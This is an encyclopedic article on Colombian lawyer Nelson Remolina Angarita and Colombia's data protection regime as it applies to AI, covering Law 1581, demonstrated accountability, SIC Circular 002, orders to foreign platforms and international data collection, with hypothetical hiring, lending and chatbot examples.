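# Nelson Remolina Angarita on AI accountability and regulation in Colombia

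## Remolina's career and the Colombian data protection law behind it

Nelson Remolina Angarita is a Colombian lawyer and law professor at Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá who writes on data protection, electronic commerce, internet regulation and artificial intelligence (AI). From 2018 to 2022, Remolina was deputy superintendent for personal data protection at the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC, from its Spanish name), Colombia's data protection regulator. Remolina's approach to AI rests mainly on three ideas. The first is that organisations must be able to prove to the regulator that they handle personal data properly, a duty Colombian lawyers call demonstrated accountability (*responsabilidad demostrada*). The second is that national law must apply to companies that collect people's data from another country. The third is that human dignity limits what technology may do.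 These ideas build on the general data protection law that Colombia enacted in 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT.

### From the university to the regulator and back

Remolina studied law at Universidad de los Andes and earned a Master of Laws at the London School of Economics and later a doctorate at Pontificia Universidad Javeriana. According to a Los Andes biography, Remolina spent 17 years on the university's permanent teaching staff before moving to the SIC, and for part of that time directed the undergraduate programme and the commercial law specialisation. Spain's data protection agency awarded Remolina its 2014 international prize for research on data protection in Ibero-American countries.

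Remolina and a group of specialists founded GECTI, the law faculty's study group on the internet, electronic commerce, telecommunications and computing, on 5 October 2001, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Grupo de Estudios en internet Comercio electrónico, Telecomunicaciones e Informática*. GECTI publishes books, opinion columns and a numbered series of academic papers, and runs conferences and training courses. One of the books is Flórez Rojas, Cano Martínez and colleagues' *Derecho de las tecnologías y las tecnologías para el derecho* (2022), on the law of technologies and technologies for the law. A conference programme from Universidad de los Andes lists a talk by Remolina on transparency and explainability when decisions about people rely on AI tools.

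In 2008 Remolina also founded the Ciro Angarita Barón Observatory, which follows data protection in Colombia. In a 2010 study posted on its website, he asked whether Colombian law met the European standard. He counted more than seventy sets of rules since 1951 that touched on personal data, but nearly all were mainly about other subjects, such as medical records, fingerprints, census returns and criminal records. Only a 2008 law on credit and commercial data dealt with data protection at any length. People who wanted to know what a shop could do with a customer's details, or a school with a pupil's, had to work it out from the Constitution.

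Remolina held the SIC post from October 2018 to 31 March 2022 and was in charge of enforcing a statute whose draft Remolina had criticized in detail before the Constitutional Court seven years before taking office. The guides and orders from that period are acts of the SIC, so they do not by themselves show what Remolina thinks.

Back at Los Andes, Remolina became director of the law faculty's school of postgraduate and continuing education. The Org's *Nelson Remolina Angarita*, a profile on a career-data site, dates that job from June 2022 to December 2023 and lists Remolina as director of the master's in law, technology and digital society since January 2025. The entry on the master's looks out of date, since *Juan David Gutierréz*, a page on a former student from St Antony's College, Oxford, names Gutiérrez as the programme's director. Gutiérrez is an associate professor at Los Andes who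 studies AI and public policy. Universidad de los Andes describes the degree as a consolidation of more than 20 years of research and teaching by Remolina's group, GECTI.

### A constitutional right and a special kind of law

Article 15 of the 1991 Constitution entitles everyone to know, update and correct the information about them that public and private bodies hold in databases and files. Colombian lawyers call this right *habeas data*. In *Sentencia C-748/11* (2011), its ruling on the data protection bill, the Constitutional Court recounted how its understanding of the right had changed. It first treated habeas data as part of the right to privacy, which covers private and family life. A competing line of cases tied it to the free development of the personality. Since 1995 the prevailing view has been that habeas data is a fundamental right of its own. Its core is informational self-determination,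 which means that people decide, within the limits of the law, who may keep, use and pass on their data.

This history matters in practice because a company could argue that someone's job history or shopping record is hardly intimate, and so free to use, if the right protected only privacy. Under the current view, the person keeps a say in how both are used.

Remolina Angarita (2011), in *Observaciones constitucionales respecto de la futura ley de protección de datos personales*, derived three fundamental rights from article 15: habeas data, the protection of personal data, and "due processing" of those data. Due processing means that nobody may collect, use or circulate personal data in a way that violates a person's other constitutional rights, such as equality, due process or good name. It is the widest of the three. A firm may hold accurate records, show them to anyone who asks, and still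 use them to treat people unequally. Much of the worry about AI concerns such uses of data, which a right to see and correct one's file does little to prevent.

Because habeas data is a fundamental right, Congress can regulate its essential elements only through a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*). Such a law needs an absolute majority in Congress and must pass within a single legislative year. The Constitutional Court then automatically reviews the text before the president may sign it. The data protection bill entered Congress on 3 August 2010 and passed on 16 December. The Court struck out three articles, on criminal record certificates and intelligence files, because Congress had added them only in the third and fourth debates. President Juan Manuel Santos signed the law on 17 October 2012, 22 months after Congress passed it.

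The special procedure covers a right's basic structure: its principles, its general limits and exceptions, and the powers it gives people. It does not cover every practical detail. The SIC can therefore tell companies how to apply the existing principles to a new technology, but it cannot create a new general exception.

Remolina submitted thirteen requests, dated 26 April 2011, for the Court's review of the bill. Remolina considered most of the bill constitutional but objected that some provisions were vague or missing. Some of these provisions matter more now than they did in 2011.

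### What Law 1581 requires

The result was Congreso de Colombia's *Ley Estatutaria 1581 de 2012* (2012), or Law 1581. The law defines personal data as any information that can be linked to an identified or identifiable individual, and processing as any operation on such data, including collection, storage, use, circulation and deletion. The data subject (*titular*) is the individual the data are about. The controller (*responsable*) is the person or organisation that makes decisions about the database or the processing, and the processor (*encargado*) handles the data on the controller's behalf.

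Remolina objected that the Colombian bill defined a controller as someone who decides, without specifying whether that meant deciding the purpose, the method or how long to keep the data. The European directive of the time tied the role to whoever sets the purposes and means of processing. Remolina warned that the Colombian term could end up covering everybody or nobody, but Congress kept its wording in the final text. The gap rarely causes problems with a customer database, since one company usually decides everything. With an AI product, the decisions may be divided among one firm that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that deploys it to the public.

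Remolina also complained that the bill left out "users", meaning those who receive personal data from someone else and act on it. The 2008 credit data law gives users specific duties. The duties and penalties in Law 1581 apply to controllers and processors, so a recipient is subject to them only if it qualifies as one or the other.

The law contains eight principles, and four of them do most of the work for AI.

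Under the purpose principle, data processing must serve a legitimate purpose, and the controller must tell the data subject what it is. Remolina thought this was too weak, because telling people the purpose achieves little if the company then uses their data for another. He asked the Court to read the principle as binding at every stage of processing, so that any use incompatible with the authorised purpose would need new and unequivocal consent. In a 2008 ruling on the credit data law, the Court had already held that nobody may process personal information for a purpose other than the one first set and authorised.

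Under the principle of freedom, consent must be prior, express and informed, and the controller must obtain it in a form that can be checked later. Article 10 waives consent for requests from public bodies acting within their powers, court orders, data of a public nature, medical emergencies, processing authorised by law for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, and civil registry data. It makes no exception for a company's legitimate interest, which is a serious obstacle for a developer that wants to train a model on personal data. The exception for public data is also narrower than it may look, because a post does not become "data of a public nature" merely by being openly accessible on a website. Article 4 forbids making personal data other than public information available on the internet unless the publisher can restrict access to the data subject and authorised third parties.

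The accuracy principle requires data to be true, complete, exact, up to date, verifiable and understandable, and it bans processing partial or misleading data. The security principle requires controllers and processors to take the technical, human and administrative measures needed to prevent loss, alteration and unauthorised access.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, meaning data that affect a person's privacy or whose misuse can lead to discrimination. These include data on health, sexual life, ethnic origin, political leanings and religious beliefs, as well as biometric data. Processing them is prohibited unless the person explicitly consents or one of a few other exceptions applies. Article 7 is stricter still for children, prohibiting any processing of their data unless the data are public in nature. Remolina considered this too absolute and asked the Court to allow processing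 that another law authorises, with the written consent of the child's legal representatives.

The general regime excludes some databases, including those for national security, intelligence, journalism and purely domestic use. It also excludes credit records covered by the 2008 law, so a bank's credit-scoring model is subject first to that law. The principles of Law 1581 still apply to these databases, within limits.

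### The regulator's powers

The SIC supervises all this through a deputy superintendent's office, which Law 1581 ordered the government to create and Remolina later headed. The SIC can open investigations after a complaint or on its own initiative, demand information, order a company to correct or delete data, and block data while a case is pending. It can also instruct controllers and processors on how to bring their operations into line with the law. When someone abroad collects data from people in Colombia, a problem on which Remolina published a book in 2015, the SIC can ask foreign authorities for help.

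Fines go up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages. At the 2025 minimum wage of 1,423,500 pesos, that is about 2.85 billion pesos, or roughly 700,000 US dollars. The ceiling does not rise with turnover, so a large technology company could easily pay the maximum. But the SIC can fine again for as long as the breach continues, and its other sanctions are more severe. It can suspend a company's data processing for up to six months and close the operation temporarily if the company has not fixed the problem by then. It can also permanently shut down an operation that involves sensitive data, which is a much bigger threat than the fine to a business built on face recognition.

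These penalties don't apply to public bodies. When a public body appears to have broken the law, the SIC passes the case to the Procuraduría General de la Nación, the office that investigates public officials. A ministry that misuses personal data in an algorithm therefore faces a different authority from a company that does the same.

### A hiring tool under the 2012 text

Suppose a company in Medellín uses software that reads CVs, scores recorded interviews and ranks the applicants. The CVs and recordings are personal data, and scoring them is a use of that data, so it counts as processing whether a person or a program does it. The company is the controller because it decides to process the data. The vendor that runs the software on the company's behalf is the processor.

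Before collecting any data, the company must tell applicants what it will do with their data and why, obtain their consent, and keep proof of it. If the stated purpose is to fill a vacancy, the vendor needs another authorisation to train its next product on the recordings, because that is a different purpose. If the software extracts biometric data from applicants' faces, the company needs their explicit consent and must tell them that they may refuse to answer questions about sensitive data. If the program misreads a CV and drops two years of experience, the ranking is based on incomplete data. The applicant can demand a correction, which the company must deal with within 15 working days, or 23 if it explains the delay. Only after that can the applicant complain to the SIC.

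Colombian law can therefore apply to an AI system without an AI statute. But Law 1581 has no article on automated decisions, and the words "algorithm", "profiling" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. No provision expressly entitles the applicant to have a human review the ranking or obliges the company to test the software for bias before using it. The applicant may ask how the company used the data, and the company would have to mention the score to answer honestly. The text does not make clear whether the company would also have to explain the score.

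A new right to human review would probably require another statutory law. Semana's *La privacidad entra en la era de la IA con una regulación* (2026) reports that a bill to bring Law 1581 closer to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation reached Congress in August 2025, and that lawyers doubt the new government will push for it to pass quickly. One of them, Daniel Duque, points out that President Abelardo De La Espriella's programme has no specific proposal on data protection. Another, Darío Cadena, notes that the bill dates from the previous administration.

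## Demonstrated accountability applied to AI systems

Law 1581 sets out what organisations must do with personal data. A decree of June 2013 added that they must be able to prove that they comply. Remolina has defended this duty since at least 2015, and data protection authorities have applied it to AI without waiting for an AI law.

### Who must prove what

Article 26 of *Decreto 1377 de 2013* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2013) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate, when the SIC asks, that they have taken "appropriate and effective" measures to meet their obligations under Law 1581 and the decree. The rule is now article 2.2.2.25.6.1 of Decree 1074 of 2015, which brings together the regulations for commerce, industry and tourism. How much a controller must do depends on its legal nature (and, for a business, its size), the nature of the data, the type of processing,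 and the risks to people's rights.

The decree does not rank these factors, and they can conflict. A face recognition start-up with five employees is a very small business, but it handles biometric data and its mistakes can be serious. Article 27 ties the administrative structure to the size of the business, so the SIC could hardly expect a compliance department, but it could still expect the start-up to have tested its product.

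If the SIC asks, the controller must describe how and why it collects personal data and explain why the data are relevant. Anyone who processes the data, including a processor, must supply evidence that suitable security measures are in place. Controllers also need tools and training to put their policies into practice, and a procedure for questions and complaints. The SIC takes such measures into account when it considers a penalty, but the decree does not make them a complete defence.

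The Spanish word *responsabilidad* means both accountability and liability, so this duty is easily confused with civil liability for harm. Someone who sues for damages has to show a loss, but the SIC can find a company in breach for failing to produce the evidence, even if its processing has harmed nobody. A company that publishes a privacy policy and changes nothing else has complied formally but has not adopted an effective measure.

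Under demonstrated accountability, a company chooses its methods, but the law sets the goals and the SIC can find the methods inadequate. This differs from self-regulation, in which companies write the rules. In *Guía GECTI para la implementación del principio de responsabilidad demostrada*, Remolina Angarita and Álvarez Zuluaga (2018) criticised the "internet of corporations", where companies' terms and conditions have more effect across borders than any national law.

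### Remolina's argument for the duty

The 2018 guide gives advice to organisations that send personal data abroad, but much of its reasoning applies to any processing. It argues that because data protection is a constitutional right, controllers must take special care and bear a high degree of legal responsibility. In an earlier survey of twenty Latin American countries, Remolina had found explicit provisions related to data protection in 70% of the constitutions. The law opposes only the abuse of personal data, so organisations may process it if they offer guarantees.

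The first international documents on data protection, from the 1980s, made organisations responsible without requiring them to demonstrate anything. Some later versions added a duty to show that the organisation's measures are useful, adequate and efficient. Remolina and Álvarez thought that accountability could be as useful or as useless as any other law if organisations did nothing to carry it out. They also thought that an organisation must both act and prove what it did.

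Remolina Angarita (2015), in *Accountability y compromiso gerencial en el tratamiento de datos personales*, predicted that accountability would fail without the commitment of senior management, because it takes money, staff and cooperation between departments. The column lists questions for a company to ask itself, such as whether the manager knows Law 1581, who is in charge of the data programme and with what resources, and whether the company could prove that the programme works. Directors have a personal reason to care, because they are jointly liable, without limit, for damage they cause through fault or intent, and the SIC can fine them individually.

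The column ends with the hope that everyone will benefit, since people have no reason to complain about a controller that does its job well. This is the weakest step in the argument, because companies can profit from uses of data that people dislike. A bank can carefully document a scoring model that its applicants would reject if they understood it. But Remolina's emphasis on fines and directors' liability suggests that the argument does not depend on goodwill alone.

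The argument for requiring proof is, if anything, stronger for AI. A rejected job applicant cannot see the training data, the test results or the other candidates' scores. The company can see some or all of them, or demand them from its supplier, so it makes sense to require the company to produce the evidence.

### How regulators carried the idea over to AI

The SIC published its first accountability guide in May 2015, three years before Remolina joined. Carson, in *Colombia Issues Accountability Guidelines, Hopes for a Trend*, described it as the first of its kind in Latin America. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD), which joins the data protection authorities of Latin America, Spain and Portugal, extended this work to AI in June 2019, when it approved a set of general recommendations and a more detailed guide, *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios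 y Derechos* (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, 2019). Remolina headed the SIC's data protection office at the time, but the detailed guide names no individual drafter, so it is evidence of the network's position rather than Remolina's.

To demonstrate accountability under the guidance, developers should keep records that show how they selected the data, how they built the algorithm and whether they tested it properly before use. They should monitor the model for bias and produce reports and statistics from the results. Everyone involved in design, development and use should have clear responsibilities, and organisations should supervise outside suppliers constantly. A supplier that has enough freedom and expertise to decide which data to obtain and how to analyse them becomes a controller itself. This partly addresses Remolina's 2011 criticism that Colombia's definition of a controller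 is too vague about what the controller decides.

The Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos also recommended an impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to people and the measures against those risks. It listed three situations in which to conduct one, the first being that the project processes personal data. Read literally, this criterion would cover nearly every AI system that deals with people, including a harmless one that sorts customer emails.

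In October 2020 the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of data protection authorities, addressed the same subject. The SIC and the authorities of Hong Kong, Germany and the United Kingdom were the main sponsors of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolución adoptada sobre la rendición de cuentas responsable [y demostrable]* (2020). The resolution urges organisations to consider twelve measures. Many resemble the RIPD's, such as keeping records and testing for accuracy and bias. Others go further: assessing the effects on human rights in general before developing or using AI, publishing the results, naming a human accountable for the system, and offering an explanation and human intervention to anyone who requests them.

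The assembly had surveyed its members that spring, and 38 replied. Of these, 68% had no specific laws or guidelines on accountability in AI. Only a minority thought organisations in their jurisdiction were ready to adopt most of the proposed measures, and only half thought they were ready for basic record-keeping. The survey also raises a difficulty for Remolina's emphasis on managers, because only half of the authorities rated personal liability for directors important or very important, making it the least popular of fourteen proposals.

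In 2021, while Remolina was still in office, the SIC opened a sandbox for AI projects, where companies could work on data protection with the regulator before launching a product. It focused on privacy by design and by default, which means building data protection into a system from the start and making the protective setting the standard one. Remolina and Álvarez had recommended the same approach in 2018, drawing on Ann Cavoukian's work from the 1990s. It helps a company that later has to prove how it protected data, because early design decisions leave dated records, while a justification written after a complaint may look like an excuse.

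### The ten instructions of Circular 002

Remolina had been gone for more than two years when the SIC issued Circular 002 on 21 August 2024. Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) treats accountability as the governing rule and privacy by design as one way to comply. It applies to controllers and processors, and also to those who supply, manage or use credit data. It has ten instructions:

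1. Organisations must weigh the processing against four criteria. It must be able to achieve its aim, there must be no milder and equally effective alternative, it must serve constitutional purposes, and its disadvantages for data protection must not exceed its benefits.
2. If the possible harm is uncertain and could be serious and irreversible, they must refrain from the processing or take precautions.
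3. They need a risk management system to identify, measure, control and monitor risks. A footnote includes human bias, technical faults, security weaknesses and errors in implementation.
4. If a product is likely to create a high risk for people, they must carry out and document a privacy impact study before design and development begin. It must describe the processing in detail, identify and classify the risks, and set out the measures against them.
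5. The data must meet the accuracy principle of Law 1581.
6. They may use differential privacy as a form of privacy by design.
7. People must be able to obtain information about the processing of their data at any time and without restrictions.
8. They must take security measures, as Law 1581 already requires, and the authorities must be able to audit them.
9. Organisations may not take private, semi-private or sensitive data from the internet and use them without authorisation, even if the data are publicly accessible.
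10. They must have relevant, efficient and demonstrable strategies to guarantee people's rights under the two data protection laws.

The sixth instruction refers to differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to calculations so that the results reveal little about any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε is called the privacy budget. An ε of 0.1 allows a change of up to about 10.5%. A smaller budget protects people better but makes the results less accurate. The instruction presents the technique as an option, but the circular's introduction requires anyone who analyses data to train an AI system to apply mathematical techniques that prevent identification, so a developer could reasonably ask which passage to follow.

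The circular is stricter than the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution in one respect, because its instructions come from a regulator that can impose penalties. But it does not require organisations to take several of the assembly's measures, such as publishing their impact studies, offering human review and explaining individual decisions. It mentions bias only in the footnote on risk. The SIC may have had little choice about human review, because requiring it would probably take a new statutory law.

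Remolina returned to AI in *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos*, a 255-page report for the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), an intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation among the region's countries. The report proposes changes to the RIPD's 2017 common standards to strengthen data protection in emerging technologies and encourage their ethical and responsible use. AI has its own set of proposals but is not the report's main focus. Remolina explains these proposals in no more than a page, while neurotechnology gets a separate proposal and a model law. The report also examines the European Union's AI Act, including its fundamental rights impact assessment and its right to an explanation.

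The Remolina Angarita report compares the proactive accountability measures in international documents and national laws. Its good practices include giving organisations tools to comply and prove it, and helping small and medium-sized businesses. Remolina and Álvarez had seen the need for such help in 2018, writing that many data controllers did not know what to do and most could not afford specialist advice. They warned that without help, the protection of people's data would depend on how much money the company had.

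### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank in Cali plans to score personal loan applicants with a model. It will train the model on its past loans and combine each application form with credit bureau records. The 2008 credit data law covers those records, and its own accountability article, 19A, requires measures to be "verifiable" as well as appropriate and effective. The Financial Superintendency oversees how banks apply the 2008 law, so the bank may have to show part of its evidence to that authority and part to the SIC.

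Before launch, the bank should have an impact study dated before design work began. The model could reject people because of an outdated debt record, or learn from old decisions in which loan officers treated some neighbourhoods unfairly. The bank must also prove that past borrowers authorised the use of their data for training, which they may not have done if they only agreed to the processing of a loan.

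The first instruction of the circular would affect the choice of data. If access to applicants' phone contacts raised the share of future defaults that the model identifies from 71% to 72%, the bank would struggle to show that the gain outweighs the intrusion, especially since the contacts are also other people's data. It should therefore keep a record of the comparison and of the decision to leave the contacts out. It should also keep the model's test results on loans that were not used to train it, broken down by groups such as age, sex and region. The circular does not expressly require this breakdown, but without it the bank could hardly show that it had measured the risk of bias.

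The bank has to keep collecting evidence once the model is in use. For each score, it should record the model version and the data used to calculate the score. If an update raised the rejection rate for applicants under 25 from 30% to 45%, a monthly report would show the SIC when the bank noticed the change, who investigated it and whether the bank withdrew the update, whereas a policy promising fair treatment would be of little use.

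Suppose a nurse complains about a bank's rejection, and the credit record shows a default on a debt that the nurse paid two years ago. The bank should be able to find the data behind the score, trace the mistake to its source, have it corrected, run the application again and prove that it answered the complaint on time. Colombian law is less clear about whether the bank must tell the nurse how much the old debt affected the score. The RIPD recommends disclosing the variables and their weights where possible, but its guidance does not bind the bank. The bank would still be wise to have the answer ready, because under the 2013 decree the SIC can demand an explanation of why the data are relevant.

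### Three objections

A company can reduce these accountability measures to paperwork by buying a template for the impact study, giving its staff an hour of online training and filing the certificates. Article 27 of the decree encourages this a little, because it gives weight to the existence of measures and policies when the SIC considers a penalty. Remolina and Álvarez anticipated the problem and insisted that an organisation must show real and effective compliance in its work, not just issue documents. But they also recommended contracts and other documents as the most practical form of proof, which again lets a company rely on paperwork.

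Some evidence of accountability for AI is hard to produce without doing the work it documents. Error rates on new cases, logs of corrected decisions and records of a product the company decided not to launch are better evidence of its conduct than a signed policy. The SIC can already demand proof that measures are effective, but neither the decree nor the circular specifies which test results an AI developer must keep, which leaves companies considerable freedom to do the minimum.

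Accountability also needs a regulator that can check compliance. The decree requires proof when the SIC asks for it, so a company that never expects to be asked has little reason to prepare. The SIC also needs people who can tell a sound test from a misleading one. The duty to provide proof does make inspections easier, because the SIC can request the company's file instead of reconstructing a model from the outside, and can treat a gap in the file as a possible breach.

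Other people could do some of the checking. The Madrid Resolution of 2009, a set of international standards that Remolina cited in the 2015 column, required organisations to be able to prove compliance to data subjects as well as to the authorities. The Global Privacy Assembly likewise extended accountability to people affected by AI decisions. The general duty in Colombia's decree is narrower, requiring proof only at the SIC's request. The rejected nurse can ask for information and complain, but no provision clearly entitles the nurse to see the bank's impact study. The objection remains a serious one in Colombia as long as that is the case.

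The last objection is that some harms involve no personal data. A program that miscalculates the load on a bridge can kill people without processing information about any of them. Data protection law does not cover that program, though it would cover a bank that calculated neighbourhood averages from its customers' accounts to decide which branches to close, because the calculation itself uses personal data. The assembly's resolution covers human rights and wider social and economic effects, but it only urges organisations to act. Circular 002 mentions dignity and other human rights, but it applies only to the processing of personal data. An engineering regulator could require the developer to prove that it had tested the calculations, but the regulator would need a legal basis other than Law 1581.

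## Data collected from abroad and common rules for Latin America

Demonstrated accountability only works if the regulator can ask a company for its evidence. The SIC can question companies in Colombia, but many that hold Colombians' data have no office there. In *Recolección internacional de datos personales*, a book published in Madrid in April 2015, Remolina argued that rules on sending data abroad do not cover foreign companies that collect the data themselves.

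### Two ways for health data to leave Bogotá

Suppose a woman in Bogotá tells a private clinic about her panic attacks, and the clinic sends her file to a company abroad that runs a medical chatbot. This is an international transfer, in which the clinic is the controller and the exporter. Law 1581 generally forbids sending personal data to a country without adequate protection, unless an exception applies, such as the patient's express consent. If something goes wrong, the SIC can question the clinic, read its contract with the chatbot company and fine the clinic.

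If she types the same details into the chatbot on her phone, this is international collection, because the company gathers the data directly from her. She is the data subject rather than a controller exporting a database, so the transfer rules do not bind anyone in Colombia. If the company has no Colombian office, the SIC also has no local firm to question.

Services can mix the two. If her employer buys the chatbot for its staff and decides what they use it for, the employer is a controller in Colombia and is responsible for that decision. The gap is widest for consumer products, which people sign up for on their own.

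### The argument for reaching foreign collectors

Congreso de Colombia's bill *Proyecto de Ley 106 de 2015 Senado* (2015) adopts much of the book's reasoning, and its drafters thanked Remolina for his help. They start from a 2001 Constitutional Court ruling that people keep their constitutional rights on the internet, and conclude that a right to data protection that stops at the border is incomplete.

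The next premise is that collecting data from abroad is now routine. About 3.04 billion people used the internet in June 2014, up from 361 million at the end of 2000. A study coordinated by European authorities found 16,555 cookies on 478 websites, or about 35 per site. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device and can read later. The drafters count every internet user as a potential international collector, because anyone with a connection can look up a stranger. This is true, but it exaggerates the regulator's problem, which comes mostly from companies with millions of accounts.

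The drafters say that foreign collectors tend to reply that only the law of their own country applies to them. That law may offer little protection. By Remolina's count, 39.4% of the world's countries had a general data protection law in mid-2014, compared with 96% in Europe and 29% in the Americas.

The last premise is that no worldwide treaty will solve the problem soon. According to Habeas Data Colombia, the website of the observatory Remolina founded, a binding global agreement is unlikely because states rank human rights, business and the needs of government differently, so national legislators and regulators should act on their own. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the lack of a treaty is a good reason to try national law but does not make it effective against a company on another continent.

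The book's remedies fall into seven groups, and the observatory concedes that none is sufficient alone. They are national rules, international rules and cooperation, stronger data protection authorities, education, technical measures, basic principles against impunity online, and advice on avoiding both fear of technology and fascination with it.

The 2015 bill proposed the national remedy in two short amendments. One would have extended Law 1581 to anyone abroad who handles the data of people living or located in Colombia, over the internet or by any other means. The other would have given the SIC explicit power to investigate these data handlers and block data temporarily.

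A second bill followed in 2016, but Congress passed neither. Remolina Angarita (2016), who helped write the second, defended it after the newspaper *El Tiempo* reported that it would revive a "right to be forgotten". He replied that the bill did not mention such a right and kept the law's exclusion of journalistic and editorial content, so the SIC could not use it to block a newspaper's archive. This is a good answer for newspapers but less reassuring for someone who criticises a politician on social media, since an ordinary post may not count as editorial content.

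### One article, two readings

Article 2 of Law 1581 covers processing in Colombian territory. It also covers controllers and processors established elsewhere if international rules or treaties make Colombian law apply to them.

In November 2014 the SIC's legal office concluded that this did not include Facebook. It reasoned that social networks had no domicile in Colombia and so did not collect or use personal data there. But the test in article 2 is where the processing happens, and a company can do part of its processing in a country where it has no office.

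By January 2019 the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) was giving Facebook orders, although Congress had not changed the article. In a later case, the SIC found that TikTok, which it described as domiciled in Beijing, used cookies to collect data, and this finding shows how it could connect a foreign company to Colombian territory. Londoño Congote (2022), in *Tratamiento de datos personales a través de web cookies*, argues that cookies process personal data in Colombian territory. On that view, part of the processing takes place on a phone in Bogotá even if every server is in California.

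The cookie argument does not cover all data collected from abroad. A cookie may record that the woman in Bogotá opened the chatbot, but her description of the panic attacks reaches the company as a message. To cover the message, the SIC would have to say that collection happens where she types it. This reading is reasonable, since the law counts collection as processing, but it goes further than the cookie argument. Neither reading covers a company that copies Colombians' public profiles from a foreign website, because it puts nothing on a device in Colombia and nobody there sends it a message. The 2015 bill would have covered that company too, because its coverage depended on where the people were.

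An interpretation can also be reversed. Congress has had another chance to settle the matter since 2025, when *Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria número 274 de 2025 Cámara* (2025), published in the Gaceta del Congreso, proposed a partial reform of Law 1581 to adapt it to the digital economy.

### The orders to foreign platforms

The first order gave Facebook four months to improve its security protections for more than 31 million Colombian users and have the improvements certified, according to *The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce requires Facebook to reinforce security measures*, by the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC). The order was preventive, so it required changes but did not impose a fine. The SIC noted that authorities in Ireland, the United States, Canada and several other countries had taken similar action.

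Facebook Colombia S.A.S., the local subsidiary, asked the SIC to reconsider the order and also appealed it. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (2020) confirmed the order on 13 February 2020 and set a new deadline of 14 June, almost 17 months after the original order.

The SIC also used a local subsidiary in the Uber case. Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución número 59876 de 2020* (2020) records that the SIC told Uber Colombia to help make sure that Uber Technologies and the Dutch company Uber B.V. complied with its instructions. Uber appealed as well.

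In the Google case, the SIC asked how the company respected children's rights under Law 1581 when collecting their data, and whether it shared the data of minors in Colombia with third parties. Google LLC, the American company, replied in October 2019. Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución número 53593 de 2020* (2020), issued in September 2020, contained orders for Google LLC. Two months later, the SIC ordered its subsidiary, Google Colombia, to comply jointly with Google LLC. Google Colombia challenged that order, as Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución número 38869 de 2021* (2021) shows.

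The TikTok order of October 2020 went to ByteDance and two TikTok companies. The SIC found that TikTok's data policy was not in Spanish and did not meet 47.37% of the Colombian requirements, and that TikTok broke 58.33% of the rules on what a company must tell people before asking for their consent. Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución número 74519 de 2020* (2020), issued that November, gave orders to Zoom Video Communications after the SIC had asked the company whether security incidents had affected Colombians.

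Remolina was deputy superintendent throughout these cases. The Directorate of Investigations issued the orders to Google, TikTok and Zoom, and the deputy superintendent decided the appeals in those three cases and in Uber's. In Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución número 72775 de 2021* (2021), for example, the deputy superintendent ruled on the Google order 14 months after the directorate issued it. Remolina's post therefore gave him the final decision within the SIC on whether orders like those he had called for in 2015 would stand. The orders remain official acts, however, and other lawyers in the directorate had adopted the same approach.

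### Can Colombia enforce such an order?

If the chatbot company ignores the SIC, the regulator can fine it, but the company has no Colombian bank account to seize, and a court in its home country may refuse to collect another state's administrative fine. The Facebook, Google and Uber cases offer limited guidance because each company had a subsidiary in Colombia that the SIC could involve.

The TikTok and Zoom orders are better tests because the SIC addressed them to companies abroad. Both cases went to appeal, so the companies at least took part in the procedure. This suggests that a platform with many Colombian users and a reputation to protect may cooperate even without a local office. A small company with neither could still ignore the order.

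Remolina Angarita wrote that laws need extraterritorial reach to protect people online "or at least try". He also wants authorities to cooperate across borders. The SIC has used foreign authorities' work in its TikTok investigation, which took account of a US Federal Trade Commission decision on the collection of children's data.

An order can also have some commercial effect inside Colombia, even if the foreign company ignores it and never pays the fine. If the SIC has found that a chatbot mishandles health data, a Colombian insurer that buys it anyway will have trouble proving that it chose its supplier carefully.

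Conflicts between laws are harder to resolve. A court in the chatbot company's home country might order it to keep all conversations as evidence in a lawsuit, while the woman in Bogotá asks it to delete hers. The company could not obey both, and the 2015 bill had no rule for choosing between them. Regulators might agree on a solution in some cases, but they cannot set aside a court order.

The bill was also so broad that, if read literally, it covered a guesthouse in Quito that took one booking by email from Medellín. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower, applying to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A similar test in Colombia would have excluded the guesthouse but still covered a chatbot advertised to Colombians. It would also have made the law easier to defend abroad, since Colombian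 companies would not welcome an equally broad law from every country where they have a customer.

### The concept in a UN report

In July 2024, Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, proposed a new version of the UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data files in *Propuesta de actualización de la resolución 45/95 de la Asamblea General* (Brian Nougrères, 2024). Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to UN bodies. Brian Nougrères used Remolina's term "international collection", citing his book, for what she called the most common way of gathering data from people around the world, and noted that the 1990 text did not mention it.

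Remolina later disclosed that he was on the team that helped write the report, so the citation is not independent confirmation. It does show that the idea had moved from a Spanish-language law book into a formal proposal to the General Assembly.

Brian Nougrères put transfer and collection in separate principles and treated transfer in much more detail. Principle 22, on data flows, lists several ways to make a transfer lawful, such as contract clauses, certification and the data subject's authorisation. Principle 23, on international collection, requires states to take "appropriate, useful and timely" measures to protect people and to cooperate with one another. It adds that a collector's absence from the country should not lead to impunity. It does not specify the measures or which country's law prevails in a conflict.

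Another problem is that the definition covers only collectors with no physical seat or establishment in the data subject's country. The chatbot company clearly qualifies, but Google LLC might argue that its Colombian subsidiary counts as an establishment and that the principle therefore does not apply to it. In that case, ordinary territorial rules would have to apply to the parent company, which would reopen the dispute over article 2. The update would also not be binding, since the 1990 guidelines are not.

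### From a regional treaty to common standards

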